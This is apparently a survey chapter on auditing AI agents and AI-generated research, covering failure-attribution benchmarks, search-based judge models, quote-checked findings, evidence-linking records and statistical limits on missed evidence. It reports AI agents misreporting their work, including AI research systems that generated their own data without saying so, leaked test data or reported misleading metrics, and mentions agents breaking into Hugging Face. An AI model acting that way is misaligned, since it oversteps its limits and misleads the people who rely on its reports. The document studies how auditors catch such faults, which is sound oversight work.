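Most of the remaining errors probably came from the queries, since on every log the program had retrieved at least 95% of the templates and other information it needed. After repairs, all the queries on HDFS ran without a syntax error, but 15% of the answers were wrong. A query with the wrong pattern can return a plausible number without warning. An auditor should therefore read the query as well as the answer, and first check that the query finds a line known to be in the log.

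### Finding the step that made a run fail

To write a query, an auditor has to know what kind of entry to look for, and may not know this when an agent's run has failed for an unknown reason. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this problem, Who&When, which contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labeling the agent and step responsible for each failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

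They looked for the decisive error, a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if a run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the same run with step $t$ corrected and the later steps adjusted to follow from it. The decisive step is then

$$t^*=\min\{\,t : Z(\tau)=1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)})=0\,\}$$

If there are several such steps, the minimum is the earliest one. A mistake that the agents later repaired doesn't count, because correcting it would not have changed the outcome.

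Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of finding this step with GPT-4o. In the first, the model reads the whole trace at once and names a step. In the second, it reads the trace one step at a time, with all the earlier steps included, and stops at the first step it labels an error. In the third, a binary search, the model picks which half of the trace contains the most critical mistake, the program discards the other half, and this repeats until one step is left.

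The table shows how often each method identified the exact step. The short traces have at most 10 steps and the long ones up to 130. In some tests the model also received the correct answer to the task the agents had failed.

| Method | Short traces, answer shown | Short traces, answer hidden | Long traces, answer shown | Long traces, answer hidden | Tokens per long trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
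| Random choice | 19.1% | 19.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% | none |
| All at once | 12.5% | 13.5% | 5.3% | 3.5% | 17,106 |
| Step by step | 25.5% | 15.3% | 7.0% | 8.8% | 87,720 |
| Binary search | 24.0% | 16.6% | 6.9% | 6.9% | 34,659 |

All three methods did worse than chance on the short traces when the answer was hidden. Auditors usually don't have the answer either, because nobody knows the correct result of a new experiment. Reading step by step also meant processing a lot of text, because the program sends the whole trace so far at every step, so the total text sent grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

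Reading the whole trace at once was better at finding roughly where the error occurred. On the long traces, it came within five steps of the decisive error 43.1% of the time, compared with 33.6% for step-by-step reading and 36.2% for binary search. It also identified the responsible agent more often. An auditor could read the full trace once to choose a region, then examine every step in it.

These accuracies are now mostly out of date. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, asked newer models for the step directly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra named it correctly in 52.4% of the short traces. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the best model on the long traces, did so in 39.3% of them. That second figure is probably 11 of 28 traces, so it is imprecise, but it is several times the 2025 result.

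Zheng and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to find the decisive step from the internal activations (the numbers a model computes while reading) of small open-weight models. On short traces, the classifier found the step 47.6% of the time using Qwen 7B's activations, while the best of three prompts got the step from the same model 14.3% of the time. They conclude that the model encodes more about the error than its answers show. That may be true, but some of the classifier's advantage could come from patterns in the labels, because it learned from labeled traces in the same benchmark, which the prompted model didn't have.

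### When halving a trace works

Binary search is attractive for long traces because it needs few questions, at most 12 for a trace of 2,100 steps. But it works only if the answer changes exactly once along the trace, from no to yes.

One such question is whether any step so far has opened the test file. If the answer at step 1,000 is yes, the first access was at or before that step, and if it is no, any access must come later.

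Binary search can't reliably find the step where the final threshold was taken from the test data, because an agent can correct the threshold and then spoil it again. Suppose that in a 16-step run the threshold comes from the test data at steps 7 to 9 and again from step 13 to the end. A binary search checks step 8, finds a threshold taken from the test data, and discards all later steps. It then checks steps 4, 6 and 7 and reports step 7, an error that the agent had already undone at step 10. It never checks step 13, where the agent made the error that spoiled the final result.

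The question in Who&When has a different problem. "Has the decisive error happened yet?" would be a valid question for the search, because once the answer is yes, it stays yes. But a model can't answer it from the early steps alone, because whether a mistake was decisive depends on what happened afterward. After the first choice, the model also no longer sees the discarded half, which may contain the entry that shows a step to be wrong. The procedure never returns to a discarded half, so finding one step among 128 takes seven correct choices in a row. If each choice were right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the search would succeed only 21% of the time.

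Repeatedly halving the search range makes sense when each check is slow and the project saved its state at regular intervals. An auditor could then find the first saved state whose predictions depend on the test data by rerunning a check on a few states instead of all of them. Halving is unnecessary when a grep search is enough, because grep prints the first match directly.

### Making a judge open what it hasn't read

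People also miss things when they read a long record once. After agents driven by OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, investigators analyzed more than 70,000 messages and files to reconstruct the events. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators needed repeated passes, and that in each one they found evidence they had missed before.

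Raj and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested whether a language model also benefits from further passes. They first built MegaRCA-Mix, a set of 50 failed agent runs with a median length of 286,000 tokens. The tasks came from benchmarks in programming, science, data analysis and other fields. Each record includes the trace, the configuration, the system logs, the grading program's output, and files from the agent's workspace. People labeled the first consequential error in each run by type, including whether the model was at fault or something else was, such as the environment or the grading program.

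The judge is a language model with search tools and read-only access to the record. It gives a first answer, and the experimenters then continue the same session in two different ways. In the control condition, called Passive Continuation, they tell the judge three times to reconsider and verify its answer. In the other, called Continual Search, they tell it to look further:

1. In the second turn, the judge rereads the trace from the start, works out the answer again and compares it with the first.
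2. In the third turn, the software lists the files that the judge hasn't opened, and the judge has to read all of them in full. It may change its answer only to an earlier cause, and only with an exact quote as support.
3. In the fourth turn, it opens anything still unread, under the same rule, and gives its final answer.

The software keeps the list, so the judge doesn't have to track what it skipped. The instructions differ slightly for benchmarks that store each run as a single file, since there are no separate files to list.

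One run from GAIA2, a benchmark of assistant tasks, shows why files other than the trace matter. An agent had to schedule an event, email a friend and wait for a reply. After reading only the trace, the judge decided that the agent had given up after about three seconds. In the third turn, the judge opened the configuration file and a console log, which showed that the agent had waited the full 180 seconds of simulated time and that the environment had sent nothing. The judge then correctly attributed the failure to the environment.

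The table compares the first answer with the answers after four turns, on MegaRCA-Mix and four existing benchmarks. Each benchmark has its own measure, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Benchmark (runs, median tokens) | GPT-5.5, first | GPT-5.5, passive | GPT-5.5, Continual Search | Opus 4.8, first | Opus 4.8, passive | Opus 4.8, Continual Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaRCA-Mix (50, 286,000) | 0.356 | 0.569 | 0.569 | 0.471 | 0.479 | 0.608 |
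| TRAIL (148, 100,000) | 0.429 | 0.459 | 0.494 | 0.482 | 0.488 | 0.543 |
| TELBench (33, 39,000) | 0.182 | 0.212 | 0.242 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.152 |
| AgentRx (29, 7,200) | 0.310 | 0.345 | 0.241 | 0.414 | 0.379 | 0.379 |
| Who&When, short traces (126, 2,400) | 0.516 | 0.492 | 0.437 | 0.373 | 0.349 | 0.349 |

On MegaRCA-Mix, Opus 4.8's score as a judge rose from 0.471 to 0.608 with Continual Search, which tells the judge to look for unread evidence, and hardly improved without it. With Continual Search, it had opened 70.5% of the relevant kinds of files by its first answer and 98.5% by its last. Without it, the final figure was 75.6%. GPT-5.5's score rose even more, but it did just as well when simply told to reconsider, so that instruction made no difference for it.

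The MegaRCA-Mix score is an F1 for naming the right type of cause and doesn't measure whether the judge found the right line. TRAIL, whose traces come from question-answering and programming tasks, labels the place and type of every error, but the scores in the table cover only the types. A second TRAIL score gives the share of labeled errors for which the judge got both the place and type right. With Continual Search, this was 15.2% for Opus 4.8 and 20.7% for GPT-5.5. Both judges missed, misplaced or miscategorized about four fifths of the labeled errors, so neither can establish that a trace is clean.

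The gains on TRAIL were repeatable. Raj and colleagues ran Opus 4.8 four times from scratch, and Continual Search beat the passive version each time. Its average F1 was 0.524, compared with 0.477 for the passive version and 0.465 for the first answers. The headline score of 0.543 was the best of the four runs. A more expensive judge brought no clear benefit. The higher-tier Claude Fable 5 scored 0.498, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.505 and cost about a third less.

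### Voting, short traces and very long logs

On TRAIL, asking several times and taking a vote made the results worse or left them almost unchanged, so this may not give an auditor the same improvement.

| Method on TRAIL | F1, Opus 4.8 | Cost per trace | F1, GPT-5.5 | Cost per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judgment | 0.482 | $1.59 | 0.429 | $2.22 |
| Vote over four judgments | 0.430 | $6.52 | 0.383 | $8.65 |
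| Vote over four different models | 0.431 | $4.73 | 0.431 | $4.73 |
| Continual Search | 0.543 | $3.43 | 0.494 | $5.83 |

Each new judgment is made without using the earlier ones, so all four may cover the same obvious parts of the trace. A majority vote also drops any error found in only one judgment, which may be the most valuable finding in an audit. Pooling the four lists would keep those errors, but this experiment tested only voting.

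Extra turns reduced accuracy on short traces. With Continual Search, GPT-5.5 fell from 0.516 to 0.437 on Who&When, a loss of ten correct answers out of 126. On AgentRx, a set of customer-service conversations, it lost two out of 29. The judge had probably read nearly everything in its first turn, so later instructions could only pressure it to reconsider its answer. Earlier studies had found that such pressure makes models change correct answers. When a trace is short enough to read in full, an auditor should ask the judge once and check the result by other means.

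Raj and colleagues also divided each benchmark into three equal groups by record size. On the three benchmarks with long records, scores fell as the records grew, with or without the extra turns. Continual Search did no better than the first answer in the largest third of MegaRCA-Mix, where the median record was 3.4 megabytes, or in the largest third of TELBench. These groups have only 11 to 17 runs each, so the exact size at which the method stops helping is uncertain. The largest records are also the hardest for people to check, so an auditor should use a loop of short readings for them instead of Continual Search.

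Two features of this setup would need to change for an audit. First, in the last two turns, the judge may move its answer only to an earlier cause. That suits a search for the first error, but an auditor must also be free to withdraw an accusation after reading a later correction. Second, the prompts for MegaRCA-Mix, AgentRx and Who&When are written on the assumption that something went wrong. Under the Who&When prompt, the judge must pick an agent even if none made an obvious mistake, which in an audit would amount to a false accusation. An auditor's prompt should allow for a clean run, as those for TRAIL and TELBench do.

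### Detecting faulty benchmarks

Sometimes an agent fails because the test is broken. For example, a grader may require something that isn't in the instructions. Raj and colleagues checked whether Opus 4.8 could identify such defects among the 50 runs in MegaRCA-Mix, and compared it with Automated Benchmark Analysis (ABA), a procedure designed for this purpose.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
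|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Continual Search, second turn | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Continual Search, fourth turn | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| ABA | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.63 |

The judge's first answer missed nearly all the defects, with a recall of 0.05. A second turn raised recall to 0.50 with no false positives, and the third and fourth turns added nothing. Raj and colleagues attribute this gain to the files that the judge had overlooked, but in the second turn the judge only reread the trace, and the software had not yet listed any unopened files. They also don't report how the passive version did on this test, so a plain request to reconsider might have worked as well.

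Continual Search has the slightly higher F1, but an auditor may prefer ABA for a first search because it missed only 17% of the defects, while Continual Search missed half. However, about half of ABA's flags were false positives. All these rates are based on small counts, since there were only 50 runs.

### Findings that must quote the trace

Readers of an audit report need a way to check it without reading the whole trace. In EAIR, the auditing agent must support each finding with a step number and a word-for-word quote of at most 300 characters from that step. A program then checks that each cited step contains its quote and rejects the report if any citation fails.

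Ma and colleagues applied this to 100 traces that other researchers had collected from seven agent systems. They chose the traces without looking at the existing labels and hid those labels from the agent. The agent reported 29 findings with 95 pieces of evidence, and all 95 cited a real step and included a quote that the program found in that step.

In a separate experiment, the required format hardly changed what GPT-5.6 Sol found, but it made the findings much easier to check. The experiment used 100 traces from the office simulations, 44 of which contained a known failure. With the format, the model found all 44, and the program could trace the citations in 80 of its 81 findings. When the model wrote free text, it found 43, but the program could trace the citations in only 42 of its 87 findings. Results also depended on the model. With the same format, Grok 4.20 found only 18 of the 44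 failures, and a quarter of its findings had citations that didn't resolve.

A citation that passes this check proves that the agent didn't invent or misplace the quote, but the quote may still not support the finding. In the `holdout_b` case, an auditor could correctly quote the entry `holdout_b -> data/test.csv` from a trial run that the team later discarded, and wrongly conclude that the reported threshold came from it. Ma and colleagues therefore assess separately whether the cited steps establish the violation and its effect. They treat a finding that doesn't establish the effect as a lead.

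This second assessment matters because the agent reported problems in many traces that had no planted failure. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 33 of 56 such traces. Some of these problems may have been real, since the simulations could go wrong in unplanned ways. In a later audit of 100 repaired simulations, the agent filed 30 findings that went beyond the planted failures. Ma and colleagues classed 14 as related risks between agents, 14 as ordinary operating failures and 2 as mere leads, distinctions that a program that only compares quotes can't make.

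Valid citations also can't show what the agent missed or what the trace never recorded. Before the audit, Ma and colleagues check that the record covers every stage of the work and includes the final outputs and all the organization's rules. Even rules that no agent consulted must be included, since the failure may be that an agent ignored one.

An auditor can't quote a log line to show that something never happened. To report that nothing read the test file, the auditor has to cite the search instead, with the exact commands, the files they covered and a list of any files left unopened.

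## Search-based audits of AI-generated research

An AI agent that does research leaves behind a paper, the code it ran and logs of its decisions. Luo and colleagues measured how much the code and logs help an auditor. For each of four faults, they assembled 200 agent-made projects, half of which had the fault. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, judged each project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, code and logs.

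| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy with code and logs | Faulty projects flagged, with code and logs | Clean projects flagged, with code and logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing benchmarks that flatter the method | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Leaking test data into training or tuning | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Reporting misleading metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Reporting only the run with the best test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
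| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78% | 30% |

With only the paper, the model did about as well as random guessing. The gains with code and logs are unlikely to be due to chance. Luo and colleagues report p-values below 10⁻⁷ for all four faults, but the table's figures imply a p-value of about 0.002 for benchmark choice. The study can't show whether the code or the logs helped more, because the model received both or neither.

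The false positives would be a serious problem in practice. If the model's errors on the four faults were independent, it would wrongly report at least one fault in 77% of projects that have none.

The experimenters put the code and the necessary logs into the model's prompt, with a list of signs to look for, so the model didn't have to search for anything. To create examples of leakage, they edited a project's code so that the training data included the test data, then changed the logs to match. The study therefore shows how valuable the evidence is to an auditor who already has it, but doesn't measure how often an auditor would find it. Even with the evidence in its input, the model missed 22% of the faults.

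In another experiment, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, so a valid run should score at most about 80% or 70%. Scores above that limit helped identify which runs to read closely. The AI Scientist v2, an automated research system, exceeded the limit in five of 20 runs and reached 100% in three. The code from those five runs showed that the system had used only part of the data or generated its own, and the papers sometimes didn't mention this. The check can miss the same fault when the score is below the limit. In one run, another system, Agent Laboratory, generated its own data but scored 66%, when the limit was 70%.

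### Searching a repository claim by claim

An auditor who has to search for evidence can start from the paper's claims. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes ReAgent, a program that turns each claim in a paper into a record of the method, dataset, settings, metric and reported result. ReAgent then reads the repository's README, configuration files and the scripts that start the experiments, and uses them to choose which code to read closely. After linking each claim to the relevant code, it runs the experiments where it can.

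Reading the code and running it catch different faults. A script may contain the right method but never have produced the reported number, which reading alone can't reveal. A rerun may also reproduce the number exactly even though the code uses a different method from the one in the paper.

In the `holdout_b` case, the first stage would probably find nothing wrong, because you can't tell from the README or the script which file the name refers to. But the rerun would fail without the launch command, which the team didn't save, so the auditor would know that something is missing.

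The evidence needed for an audit is often missing. Shen and colleagues started with 188 repositories made by research agents and had to set aside 92, 79 because the data or trained models were unavailable, ten because the source code was missing, and three because there was no report. They labeled these repositories unverifiable rather than inconsistent. An auditor should make the same distinction, since missing evidence doesn't prove a claim false.

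### Audit agents on DiscoveryAgent's records

Queen and colleagues designed DiscoveryAgent so that audit agents could search its records easily. The system tests one hypothesis per round through a series of queries to specialized agents. After each query, it saves a checkpoint with the question, the result and the state of the agents, and after each round it writes a report. It also stores each version of the code, labeled by round and query. An audit agent can grep the reports for the subject of a claim, open the query that produced the result, and then read the code as it stood at that step.

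To test this, Queen and colleagues took reports on one task, classifying variable stars, from DiscoveryAgent, the commercial AI scientist Kosmos and a coding agent that ran in a loop. They extracted 50 claims from each report and altered 25 of them, for example by changing a number, exaggerating an effect or removing a caveat. They repeated this with five different selections of claims per system. Every audit used the same model in the same software, with read-only access to the system's trace and no internet connection. The auditor labeled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain, and only "misrepresented" counted as a detection.

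GPT-5.6 Sol averaged an F1 of 0.965 when auditing DiscoveryAgent's traces, or about two mistakes per 50 claims. It scored lower on the other two systems' traces, and smaller models scored lower still on those.

When the auditor had only the report and no trace, F1 fell to 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the auditor evidently flagged few of them. That is reasonable, since most of the altered claims would look plausible to anyone who couldn't check them.

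Queen and colleagues attribute DiscoveryAgent's lead to its organized records. To check whether its altered claims were just easier to spot, they had other language models rate the difficulty of each alteration without knowing which system it came from. Recall was still higher on DiscoveryAgent's traces at each level of difficulty. But the three traces differed in content as well as organization, and DiscoveryAgent's own developers ran the test. A stronger test would be to rearrange one trace in several ways and ask the same questions about each version.

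The score also measures only whether a report matches its trace. If an agent makes a scientific mistake and reports it faithfully, the claim counts as supported. In a separate study of immune cells, DiscoveryAgent treated genes as related because their names began with the same letters, such as "CD". The mistake, found in a later audit, undermined the conclusion of that round of research.

### Four errors that auditors missed

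The errors that GPT-5.6 Sol missed are more useful for planning an audit than the average scores. Queen and colleagues describe four of these errors, all in the traces of the other two systems.

The first is the inflated 58.7% figure described earlier for the share of the data with measurements in one color band. Half the auditors missed it because the dataset summary in Kosmos's trace only pointed to the true value. An auditor who finds a reference like this should follow it before giving a verdict.

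In the second case, the report said that the classifier confused two rare types of star 34% of the time, while the true rate was 43%. The true rate appeared only in the output of a notebook, a file that stores code together with its printed results, and not in the main results table. Five of nine auditors caught the error. Searching for "43" would have found the true rate, but an auditor who has only the report doesn't know that number. The auditor can still search for the reported 34%, and has reason to doubt it if it appears nowhere in the trace, even with different rounding.

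No auditor caught the third error, the missing warning about reused validation data described earlier. The report contained no false number to look up, so to find the omission, an auditor would have to list the data each experiment used to choose a model and the data it used for the final evaluation, then compare the two.

In the fourth case, the report overstated the classifier's F1 scores on rare types of star, and seven of nine auditors noticed. The coding agent's summaries mixed scores from several versions of the model, so an auditor could find a real score that seemed to match the claim but belonged to a different version.

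The first three look like failures to find the evidence, and the fourth like a failure to recognize which evidence applied. These explanations are plausible but unproven, because Queen and colleagues don't report testing whether the auditors would catch the errors when given the missed passages.

### Eight reviewers and 36 planted errors

Queen and colleagues also tested whether audit agents help human reviewers. They had a language model plant 36 errors in a paper about one of DiscoveryAgent's projects, after removing the easiest candidate errors. Eight machine learning researchers then each had an hour to review the paper. Four had the paper and code and could use keyword search but no AI tools. The other four also had the checkpoints and an audit agent to question.

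| Average per person, except the last row | Paper and code | With audit agent and checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reported problems that matched a planted error, whole group | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The difference is large, but with four people per group, one unusually good or bad reviewer could change it a lot. The second group also had both an AI assistant and more evidence, so the study can't show how much each contributed. Giving the first group a general coding agent, or the checkpoints without an agent, would have separated the two effects.

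Even with the audit agent, the average reviewer found less than 10% of the planted errors. The same kind of agent had scored 0.965 when it received a list of 50 claims and had to label every one. The tests used different papers and errors, so the scores aren't comparable, but having a list probably helped. A reviewer with an hour and a full paper has to choose what to ask about, and the agent never checks the claims that nobody raises. It would be safer to have the agent extract every claim first and then check each one.

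The reviewers also corrected the agent. In one case, the agent reported an inconsistency in the paper's statistics, and the reviewer pointed to a figure that seemed to contradict this finding. The agent then realized it had compared two different quantities and withdrew the finding.

### Errors of judgment when nothing is hidden

When an auditor misses an error in a large trace, it is hard to tell whether it failed to find the evidence or misjudged it. Dong avoided this problem by using material small enough for the auditor to read in full, so almost every miss was a failure to understand or judge what it had read.

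Dong ran three studies of scientific work, covering code, reported results, and data, and fixed the hypotheses and main analyses in advance. GPT-5.6 Terra was the main auditor in all three. As in the study of Python programs, one blocking objection in any reading counted as a flag.

| Material | Readings | Faulty items flagged | Clean items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, with the whole research problem as the task | 8 | 87.7% of 81 | 68.7% of 150 |
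| The same code, with one step as the task | 8 | 72.8% of 81 | 36.0% of 150 |
| Results falsified consistently in every file | 4 | 23 of 25 | 12 of 74 |
| Data tables | 4 | 65 of 140 | 4 of 140 |

The code came from SciCode, a benchmark that divides research problems into steps and has numerical tests written by scientists. The auditor saw a program for one step but not its tests. The instructions originally opened with the whole research problem, and the auditor sometimes objected that the program didn't solve all of it. Dong then rewrote the instructions to name the single step as the task, without changing the programs. The auditor caught fewer defective programs after this change, but the share of correct programs it flagged fell by almost half. An auditor therefore needs to know which claim the code is supposed to support.

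Some of these errors may come from flaws in the benchmark. Dong cites an expert review that found contradictory instructions in some SciCode problems and tests that reject correct solutions.

In the results study, the model caught most of the consistent falsifications by calculating the answer from the code. In one case it calculated a value of 1 where the report gave 1,000. Two of its 23 detections relied on wrong calculations. It also flagged 12 items that were meant to be clean. Eight of these had real defects that Dong had introduced by accident, such as a report that named the wrong source for a program's inputs, and the other four flags were wrong. Anyone who tests an auditor on supposedly clean material should read every flag before counting it as a false positive.

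The data study shows that a model can miss errors in data it has been given. Each item was a table of 120 rows with a description of every column. The model found none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows, although a short program can detect these reliably. It also found none of the 20 in which Dong had shuffled some of the values in one column. But it detected errors that require some knowledge of the subject. In one table, the radii of three atoms had a range of 135 picometers while their average was given as 1.6, and the model flagged this as impossible. Of the 140 faulty tables, a program written from the column descriptions flagged 92, the model flagged 65, and together they flagged 112.

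Some errors escape because nobody has defined what would count as correct. In the earlier study of short Python programs, the first three model families all missed 57 of the 110 defective programs. Two models that rated these misses agreed that in 44 of them, the instructions didn't specify what the program should have done. The claims an audit checks can have the same problem. "We tuned the threshold on validation data" is either true or false, but an auditor can't use logs to determine whether a method is "robust" until someone defines the word.

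The remedy depends on which step failed. More searching helps only if the auditor hasn't seen the decisive line. If the auditor has seen it, a more precise question, a calculation or a second opinion is a better remedy. Telling the auditor to be more suspicious is a poor substitute. When Dong added an instruction to look for behavior that the visible tests didn't cover, recall on the Python programs rose from 30.0% to 60.9%, but the share of correct programs flagged rose from 16.0% to 36.7%.

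### No direct comparison of search methods

A brief search of arXiv found no published study that compares BM25, embeddings and grep on the same audit of research, which is weak evidence that none exists. The studies above varied other things. Luo and colleagues changed the evidence the auditor received, Queen and colleagues changed whose trace it searched, and Dong changed the task and the auditor.

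The evidence on search methods comes from bug fixing and from questions about documents and chat histories, so it may not apply to audits of AI-generated research. Claims in papers rarely name functions or error messages, which might favor embeddings, but audits also depend on exact numbers and file names, which favor grep.

An experimenter could easily adapt Queen and colleagues' experiment to compare search tools by keeping the trace, the altered claims and the auditor fixed and changing only the tool. The most useful measurement would be whether the decisive passage appeared in the tool's output, recorded separately from whether the auditor reached the right verdict. The set should include claims like the one with the missing warning, where the evidence is spread over several records. Otherwise, the results would overstate the ability of a tool that is good at finding single numbers.

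### Recording the evidence while the research runs

Much of the difficulty comes from reconstructing, after the fact, which evidence belongs to which claim. A research system could record this as it works. Dong's check on reported results, a simple version of this, requires every number in a report to come with a file name and a quotation from that file. A program then confirms that the quotation is in the file and contains the same number. This check caught all 49 reports that disagreed with their results file or log.

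Yin and colleagues propose extending this to every claim. In their scheme, each claim is a record with its own identifier. A second record links the claim to its evidence and contains the field the system read, the value it found and how that value relates to the claim. A third contains the verdict of a checker, which may be a program or a person. In one of their examples, a draft reports 87.4 but the linked table of metrics contains 84.7, so the checker marks the claim as failed. The system never overwrites old records, so the failed claim remains visible after someone corrects the draft.

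These records replace part of the search with a lookup. An auditor could get a complete list of claims whose values differ from their sources, or of claims with no evidence, without ranking results or guessing names. Yin and colleagues also require every final claim to have linked evidence, a failed check or a label saying it is unsupported, which makes gaps in the evidence visible.

*ScientistOne* (2026), which describes an automated research system, scores a paper by the share of its numbers that trace to a matching entry in the experiment log. An auditor can start with the numbers that don't match.

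In the invented project, the tuning script would need to record the file it opened, `data/test.csv`, and the claim about validation data would need to link to that record. The auditor could then refute the claim in one step, without searching for `holdout_b`. If the script recorded only the name used in the code, the auditor would still have to discover that the name refers to the test file.

Yin and colleagues haven't tested their proposal. They suggest comparing it with the best existing records and measuring whether reviewers find unsupported claims faster.

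Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) built a similar working system, described in *LEDGER*. It runs beside a coding agent, in this case OpenAI's Codex, and copies the full session transcript. A program splits the transcript into messages, commands and outputs. A language model then groups these into steps and adds links that show, for example, which command produced a file, which test checked a change and which result supports a claim.

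In one of Kim and colleagues' two case studies, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analyzing networks. The agent's final message reported a passing test run. The links showed that the first tests had covered only the function's main behavior. The agent added handling for missing nodes afterward, with a separate test. A reviewer could therefore see what each test supported. Kim and colleagues don't measure how many of the links are correct or whether reviewers catch more errors with them.

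### When the links are wrong

A link to a missing file or line is easy to detect. *AI-Research Agents in the Wild* (2026), a survey of research agents, based its findings on notes with 3,547 references to exact lines in particular versions of repositories. The researchers fetched every referenced line. They separately checked whether the evidence supported the notes, without accepting the notes as evidence for their own claims. In one group of 34 findings, the evidence clearly demonstrated 30 and contradicted none.

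The second check is essential because a link, like a quotation, can be genuine without proving the claim. Suppose the agent in the invented project linked its claim about validation data to `load_split("holdout_b")`. The line exists and appears to support the claim, so an auditor who trusts the link would stop there. A bad link can therefore be worse than none, because without it the auditor might have kept searching and found the log entry.

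Links can also leave out evidence against a claim. Kim and colleagues' system has six types of link, including "supports" and "checked by", but none for evidence that contradicts a claim. An auditor who follows only these links back from a conclusion will mostly see evidence that supports it. Yin and colleagues' records can mark evidence as weakening a claim, but only if the system or a checker noticed it. If the agent that made a mistake also writes the links, it may well leave out the same evidence it overlooked when it made the mistake.

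How far an auditor can trust a link depends on how the system created it. A program can record which files a script opened, but judging whether a result supports a sentence requires interpretation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the links their model adds can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so their interface keeps the original records accessible. They suggest processing the same session several times to see whether the links change. That would expose unstable links but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

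Even a complete set of correct links shows only that the records agree with one another, so Dong's number check passed all the consistent falsifications. *ScientistOne*'s score would have the same weakness if an agent wrote false values into its log. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) takes this limit into account. It compared a generated report with the code, settings, metrics and citations behind it and found no substantive mismatch, but audited the claims themselves separately.

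An auditor with linked records should still run some searches that ignore the links. For a claim about validation data, the search should cover every place where the code opens a data file or the log records one being opened. Any access to the test file that no claim mentions then needs an explanation.

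## Estimating how much evidence a search has missed

Suppose an auditor searches the invented project for any sign that the team tuned its threshold on test data, and finds nothing. Either there is nothing to find, or the search missed it. How reassuring the empty result is depends on the search's recall. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, work this out with Bayes' rule. Let $b$ be the probability, before the search, that the evidence exists, and let $R$ be the probability that the search would find it if it did. After an empty result, the probability that the evidence exists is

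$$\frac{b\,(1-R)}{b\,(1-R)+(1-b)}$$

If the auditor initially puts the probability that relevant evidence exists at 50%, an empty result lowers it to 44% when recall $R$ is 20%, to 17% when it is 80%, and to 1% when it is 99%. So the auditor needs some estimate of recall to interpret an empty result.

A ranked list of ten files is not enough to answer a question about all files, and an exhaustive grep that finds nothing proves only that the pattern it searched for is absent.

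In a repetitive log, the auditor can get a stronger result by describing the harmless lines and reading everything else. In the invented log, 38,000 of the 40,000 lines report a training loss. If they all have the same format, this command prints the other 2,000:

```
grep -vxE "step [0-9]+ loss [0-9.]+" run.log
```

The option `-v` prints the lines that don't match, `-x` requires the pattern to match the whole line, and `-E` selects extended regular expressions. A line that matches this pattern can't name a data file, so any entry that names one must be among the 2,000 printed lines, whatever the team called its test data. The auditor still has to recognize the entry, and the program must have logged it.

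### Sampling what the search left out

Lawyers have measured missed documents for decades, because a party to a lawsuit may have to hand over the relevant documents it holds. Blair and Maron's 1985 paper, *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, reported a test of a search system on about 350,000 pages of legal material. The system retrieved less than 20% of the relevant documents, while the lawyers needed at least 75%.

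A common check is the elusion test, in which someone reads a random sample of the documents that the search left out, which lawyers call the null set. As the law firm Sidley describes it, this set also includes documents that matched a search term but that reviewers read and rejected. An auditor could likewise include entries already read and dismissed, to test whether readers recognized the evidence as well as whether the search found it.

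Suppose a search leaves 50,000 log entries unread, and an auditor reads 300 of them at random and finds nothing relevant. If a share $p$ of the unread entries were relevant, the chance of this result would be about $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 500 of the unread entries are relevant. In general, if $n$ random draws include no relevant entry, the 95% upper limit on the relevant share is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three.

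A limit of 500 may be much higher than the auditor expects after a clean sample. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) warns that small samples with no relevant documents give a misleading impression of perfect recall. Even a large sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. In a patent dispute over a portable fan, one company sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 documents in its null set and found two relevant ones, according to the decision published by FindLaw. This suggests the search missed about 490 relevant documents, but the true number could be as high as about 1,550 at 95% confidence.

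To rule out a smaller number of misses, the auditor has to read far more:

| Conclusion at 95% confidence | Random draws needed from 50,000 entries, all irrelevant |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 500 relevant entries missed | 300 |
| Fewer than 100 missed | 1,480 |
| Fewer than 10 missed | 12,900 |
| None missed | 47,500 |

These figures come from a formula in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026). The paper also proves that a cleverer choice of entries to read can't help much if nothing is known about where the relevant ones might be. To rule out $m$ misses among $N$ unread entries, any valid procedure has to read a number of them roughly proportional to $N/m$. Rereading the search results doesn't help, because they would look the same whether all or none of the unread entries were relevant.

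Elusion tests are therefore weak when the evidence is rare. In the `holdout_b` case, only one of 40,000 entries is decisive, and a random sample of 300 would have a 0.75% chance of including it. The pattern for harmless lines works better because it uses knowledge of the log's format.

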